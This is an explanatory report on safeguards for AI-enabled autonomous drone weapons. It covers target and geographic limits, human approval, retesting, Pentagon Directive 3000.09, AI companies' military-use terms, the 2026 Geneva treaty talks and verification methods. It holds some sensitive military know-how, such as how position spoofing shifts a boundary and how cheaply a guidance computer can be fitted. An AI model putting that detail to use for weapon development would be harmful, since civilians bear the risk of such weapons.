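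A geographic limit depends on the drone measuring its own position accurately. If false satellite signals or sensor drift put that measurement off by 800 metres, the boundary shifts by 800 metres too, so careful planners draw the line well inside the area they have checked. Outsiders can test the limit by mapping where the drones come down. One wreck beyond the stated area may be an accident, but repeated wrecks there suggest that the limit doesn't work or doesn't exist.

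Limiting the types of target a drone can attack guards against recognition errors. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, which removes the hardest recognition problem. The limit is a list in the drone's software, so an army can change it quickly. Investigators can sometimes read the list in wreckage, as Ukrainian officials did in Zaporizhzhia. For radars that also warn of nuclear attack, planners need to limit attacks by location instead.

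### Human authorisation

Requiring a person to approve each target guards against the software mislabeling one and against two machines firing at each other before anyone can react. When this safeguard fails, it is usually because approval has become a formality. A crew that has seen the software get 200 targets right stops looking closely at the next one.

Airport security partly addresses this problem by sometimes inserting a false image of a gun into the scan of a real bag and recording whether the screener notices. An army could test drone crews with false targets in the same way. Without such a test, it may not know whether a crew that never rejects the software's suggestions has excellent software or isn't checking them.

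Outside observers can use the numbers of crews and attacks to estimate the most time operators could have spent on each target. If 100 operators attack 6,000 targets in an hour, each has an average of one minute per target, including the time to find it on the screen. At that rate, a government's statement that a person approved every strike may be true but give little assurance that anyone considered each one carefully.

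### Retesting after software changes

Fried estimates that drones need updates every four to six weeks, which implies 9 to 13 software versions a year. An update that trains the software to ignore a new decoy can also make it worse at a task it used to do well, so a test of one version is weak evidence about later ones.

Thorough retesting takes many flights. If a drone makes no serious error in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. Repeating those trials for every version would take 2,700 to 3,900 flights a year, and showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take ten times as many. Engineers can cheaply replay recorded footage through the new software instead, but the footage won't contain anything the enemy invents later.

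An outsider can ask the army which version it tested, when it tested it, and which version the troops are flying. If the army can't answer, it probably hasn't retested.

### Abort and self-destruct functions

An abort command lets an operator stop an attack only while the link works, and armies buy autonomy mostly for places where it doesn't. A rule for what a drone does when it loses the link, such as flying back towards friendly territory or crashing in an empty field, is therefore more useful. Observers can learn something about that rule by watching how drones behave under jamming.

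A self-destruct timer works without a communications link and stops a lost drone from drifting for hours towards a neutral border. But self-destruct mechanisms can fail. Israel's M85 bomblets carry a fuse meant to destroy any that don't explode on impact. Tests suggested that about 1 percent would stay live, but clearance experts put the figure at around 10 percent after the 2006 war in Lebanon. People clearing the ground can count such failures, which makes this one of the easiest safeguards to check. However, a drone that destroys itself also destroys the record investigators could use to learn why it attacked.

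### Hotlines and advance notice

Hotlines are meant for the period after an error, when a government has to decide whether an attack was deliberate. They are of little use if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined the American defence secretary's request to speak. How quickly each side answers during minor incidents is a fair guide to how it would respond in a serious one.

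Advance notice can help even between hostile neighbours. When Russian drones entered Poland one night in September 2025, Belarus warned the Polish military that stray drones were coming, and Poland's top general later said the warning had been useful. States can also announce exercises and test flights. Because no state will announce an attack, notice mainly keeps neighbours from mistaking routine activity for one. Neighbours can check these notices against what their radars pick up.

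### The Pentagon's review under Directive 3000.09

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 makes several of these safeguards conditions for approval. The Pentagon had until early September 2026 to update the 2023 text, so anyone told that a drone has "passed review" should ask which version applied. The 2023 procedure has two stages.

Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. They consider whether the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", whether the weapon can keep to limits of time and place, and whether there is a realistic plan for testing it. Lawyers also review it. Before troops receive the weapon, the same officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing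 the one for research and engineering. By then the makers must have shown in tests that it works, and the service must have training and procedures ready. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment can require a new review.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, though many people believe it does. The three officials may decide that a person exercises enough judgment by choosing a small area and a short time. Semi-autonomous weapons, a category that includes nearly all drones with terminal guidance, are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles from incoming fire, provided they don't target people. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

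These reviews are secret, so outsiders rarely learn which weapons went through them. Congress has required the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive and to report each year on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports are the best place to catch a gap between policy and practice, if members of Congress read them and ask questions. The secretary can also rewrite the directive, and cuts to the central testing office leave fewer people to produce the evidence that reviewers are supposed to judge.

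### Limits set by AI developers

Companies that make large AI models also restrict their use, and these restrictions have loosened. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024 while keeping a ban on developing weapons. Google gave up its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

The sharpest dispute came in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to allow any lawful use of them. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for such weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

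OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the same time. The published wording bars using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, this wording adds little to the directive and would weaken if the directive did. As a technical safeguard, OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, so a drone that lost its link couldn't use them.

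Most AI-enabled drones use small models that weapon makers train themselves, so neither company's terms apply to them. A frontier developer's refusal therefore affects planning and intelligence work more than a drone's final dive. Developers of open-weight models have even less control. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. A developer can enforce its terms only where it can see how customers use the model, and on a classified network it may see very little.

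### Geneva, September to November 2026

The only forum where states are trying to set such limits for all countries is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

In September, as the group of government experts was finishing its report, the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions. Diplomats doubted there would be any agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group did adopt a report, but Human Rights Watch calls it significantly watered down in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

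Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty within 2027. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. Six days later 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The vote did not bind the countries negotiating in Geneva.

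In the week before the conference, Russia blocked two smaller meetings by demanding that observers, especially the European Union, speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Even the United States objected to those conditions, as Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). When the main conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia also blocked the agenda, and the talks continued informally without the observers.

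*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the mandate then changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the paper's descriptions are less reliable than its sequence of events, which other reports match.

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a binding protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
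| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
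| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Under the deal, experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding.

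### The argument over existing law

Russia contended that the laws of war already govern these weapons, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, Le Poidevin reports, also says humanitarian law provides a framework. Its preference for voluntary norms predates the Trump administration. SpaceWar quotes an American official proposing a "non-binding code of conduct" in 2021. The UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, two EU diplomats told Politico.

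There are good arguments against a treaty banning autonomous weapons. An army must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm, take precautions and answer for its attacks, whatever weapon it uses. A treaty that defines today's technology may be out of date by the time enough states have ratified it. And if good software makes fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* suggested that autonomous weapons might put civilians at less risk than conventional ones.

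Most governments at the conference answered that nobody wrote these laws with automated targeting in mind. The law tells a commander to take feasible precautions, but it doesn't settle whether a drone may search a village for two hours, or how often its software may be wrong, so two armies can each obey the law as they read it and behave very differently. Supporters also disagree about how far new rules should go. In August, the United Nations and the Red Cross jointly asked for bans on some weapons and restrictions on others. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) notes that their appeal stopped short of a blanket ban. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

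The argument about existing law can't fully explain the outcome, because Friday's text would mostly have written down the law that Russia says already applies, and Russia refused to negotiate even that. More likely, Russia wants to avoid new limits on its drones while it is using them every night.

How much the deal is worth is disputed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called it pushing the can down the road, the Associated Press reports. The new mandate is slightly stronger than the previous one, under which the experts were only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). Now they are to "elaborate", or draft, the instrument itself. Such a mandate can lead to a binding treaty, as it did after the General Assembly set up a committee in 2019, on Russia's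 own proposal, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The new mandate's weak points are that it doesn't define "instrument" and that it requires consensus, which lets Russia or the United States stop the process again in 2028.

Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the convention. The secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross urged governments to prepare a parallel process like the one that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. A treaty made this way would come faster and go further, but the states with the most autonomous drones would probably stay out. The mine ban made the weapon disreputable even though Russia, China and the United States never joined, but Poland, Finland and the Baltic states later left it because they feared Russia. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also points to the convention's article on proposing new protocols, which lets a majority of members call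 a conference, though that conference would probably work by consensus too.

### Why verification is hard

Inspectors under the New START treaty could count the warheads on a missile, but with a drone they would have to check a setting that an army can change with a software update.

Even basic facts are therefore hard to establish. At a press conference before the Geneva talks, the United Nations and the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had ever used such weapons, Swissinfo reports. Yet the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, had tracked roughly 200 autonomous weapon systems deployed in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa, according to KSL. Both can be right, because the institute may be counting weapons that are able to choose targets, whether or not anyone has used them that way.

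**Mission logs** record who approved what. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check them without giving away secrets. For each attack, the army computes a short code from its record of the approval and gives only the code to an international body. Changing anything in the record would change the code. If somebody later challenges the attack, the army shows the body that one record, and the body checks that it matches the code.

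This shows that nobody has altered the record since the day of the attack, but not that the record was accurate when it was made. Random checks would help. If 1 percent of an army's attacks had no human approval, checking 50 records would give about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 300 would give a 95 percent chance. That works only if the army logs every flight, and an army with something to hide would leave out the flights with unapproved attacks. Inspectors could look for missing flights by comparing wreckage with the log.

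**Inspections** can show what a drone can't do. If it has no onboard computer that can process video, it can't recognise a truck, and if it has no radio or cable, nobody can approve a target after launch. But a guidance module costs between $70 and $300, so a drone found to have no such computer could be given one within a week. Inspecting the software would reveal more, but would also show an enemy how to fool it. A neutral laboratory could instead run the software on test images and report only whether it waits for approval. Investigators could then compare the tested version with software recovered from wreckage, as long as armies don't encrypt the drones' computers. Russia didn't encrypt the computers on its drones over Zaporizhzhia, but it is unlikely to repeat that mistake.

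Rules for **agreed conduct** cover what outsiders can observe, not the software. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies promised not to harass each other's ships in particular ways and met every year to review complaints. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Rivals could agree to keep attack drones a set distance from borders in peacetime, stay away from early-warning radars, and answer questions about a stray drone within hours.

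Such rules are the most promising of the three for preventing escalation, because radar and wreckage can reveal a breach without anyone inspecting the code, and each side can respond in kind. However, radar often misses small, low-flying drones, and the rules would not protect soldiers and civilians once a war has begun. They also would not have kept Russian drones out of Poland, since Russia already denies aiming at it. But if the rules had set a fixed distance from the border, Poland could have held Russia to it without having to prove what the drones were meant to hit.
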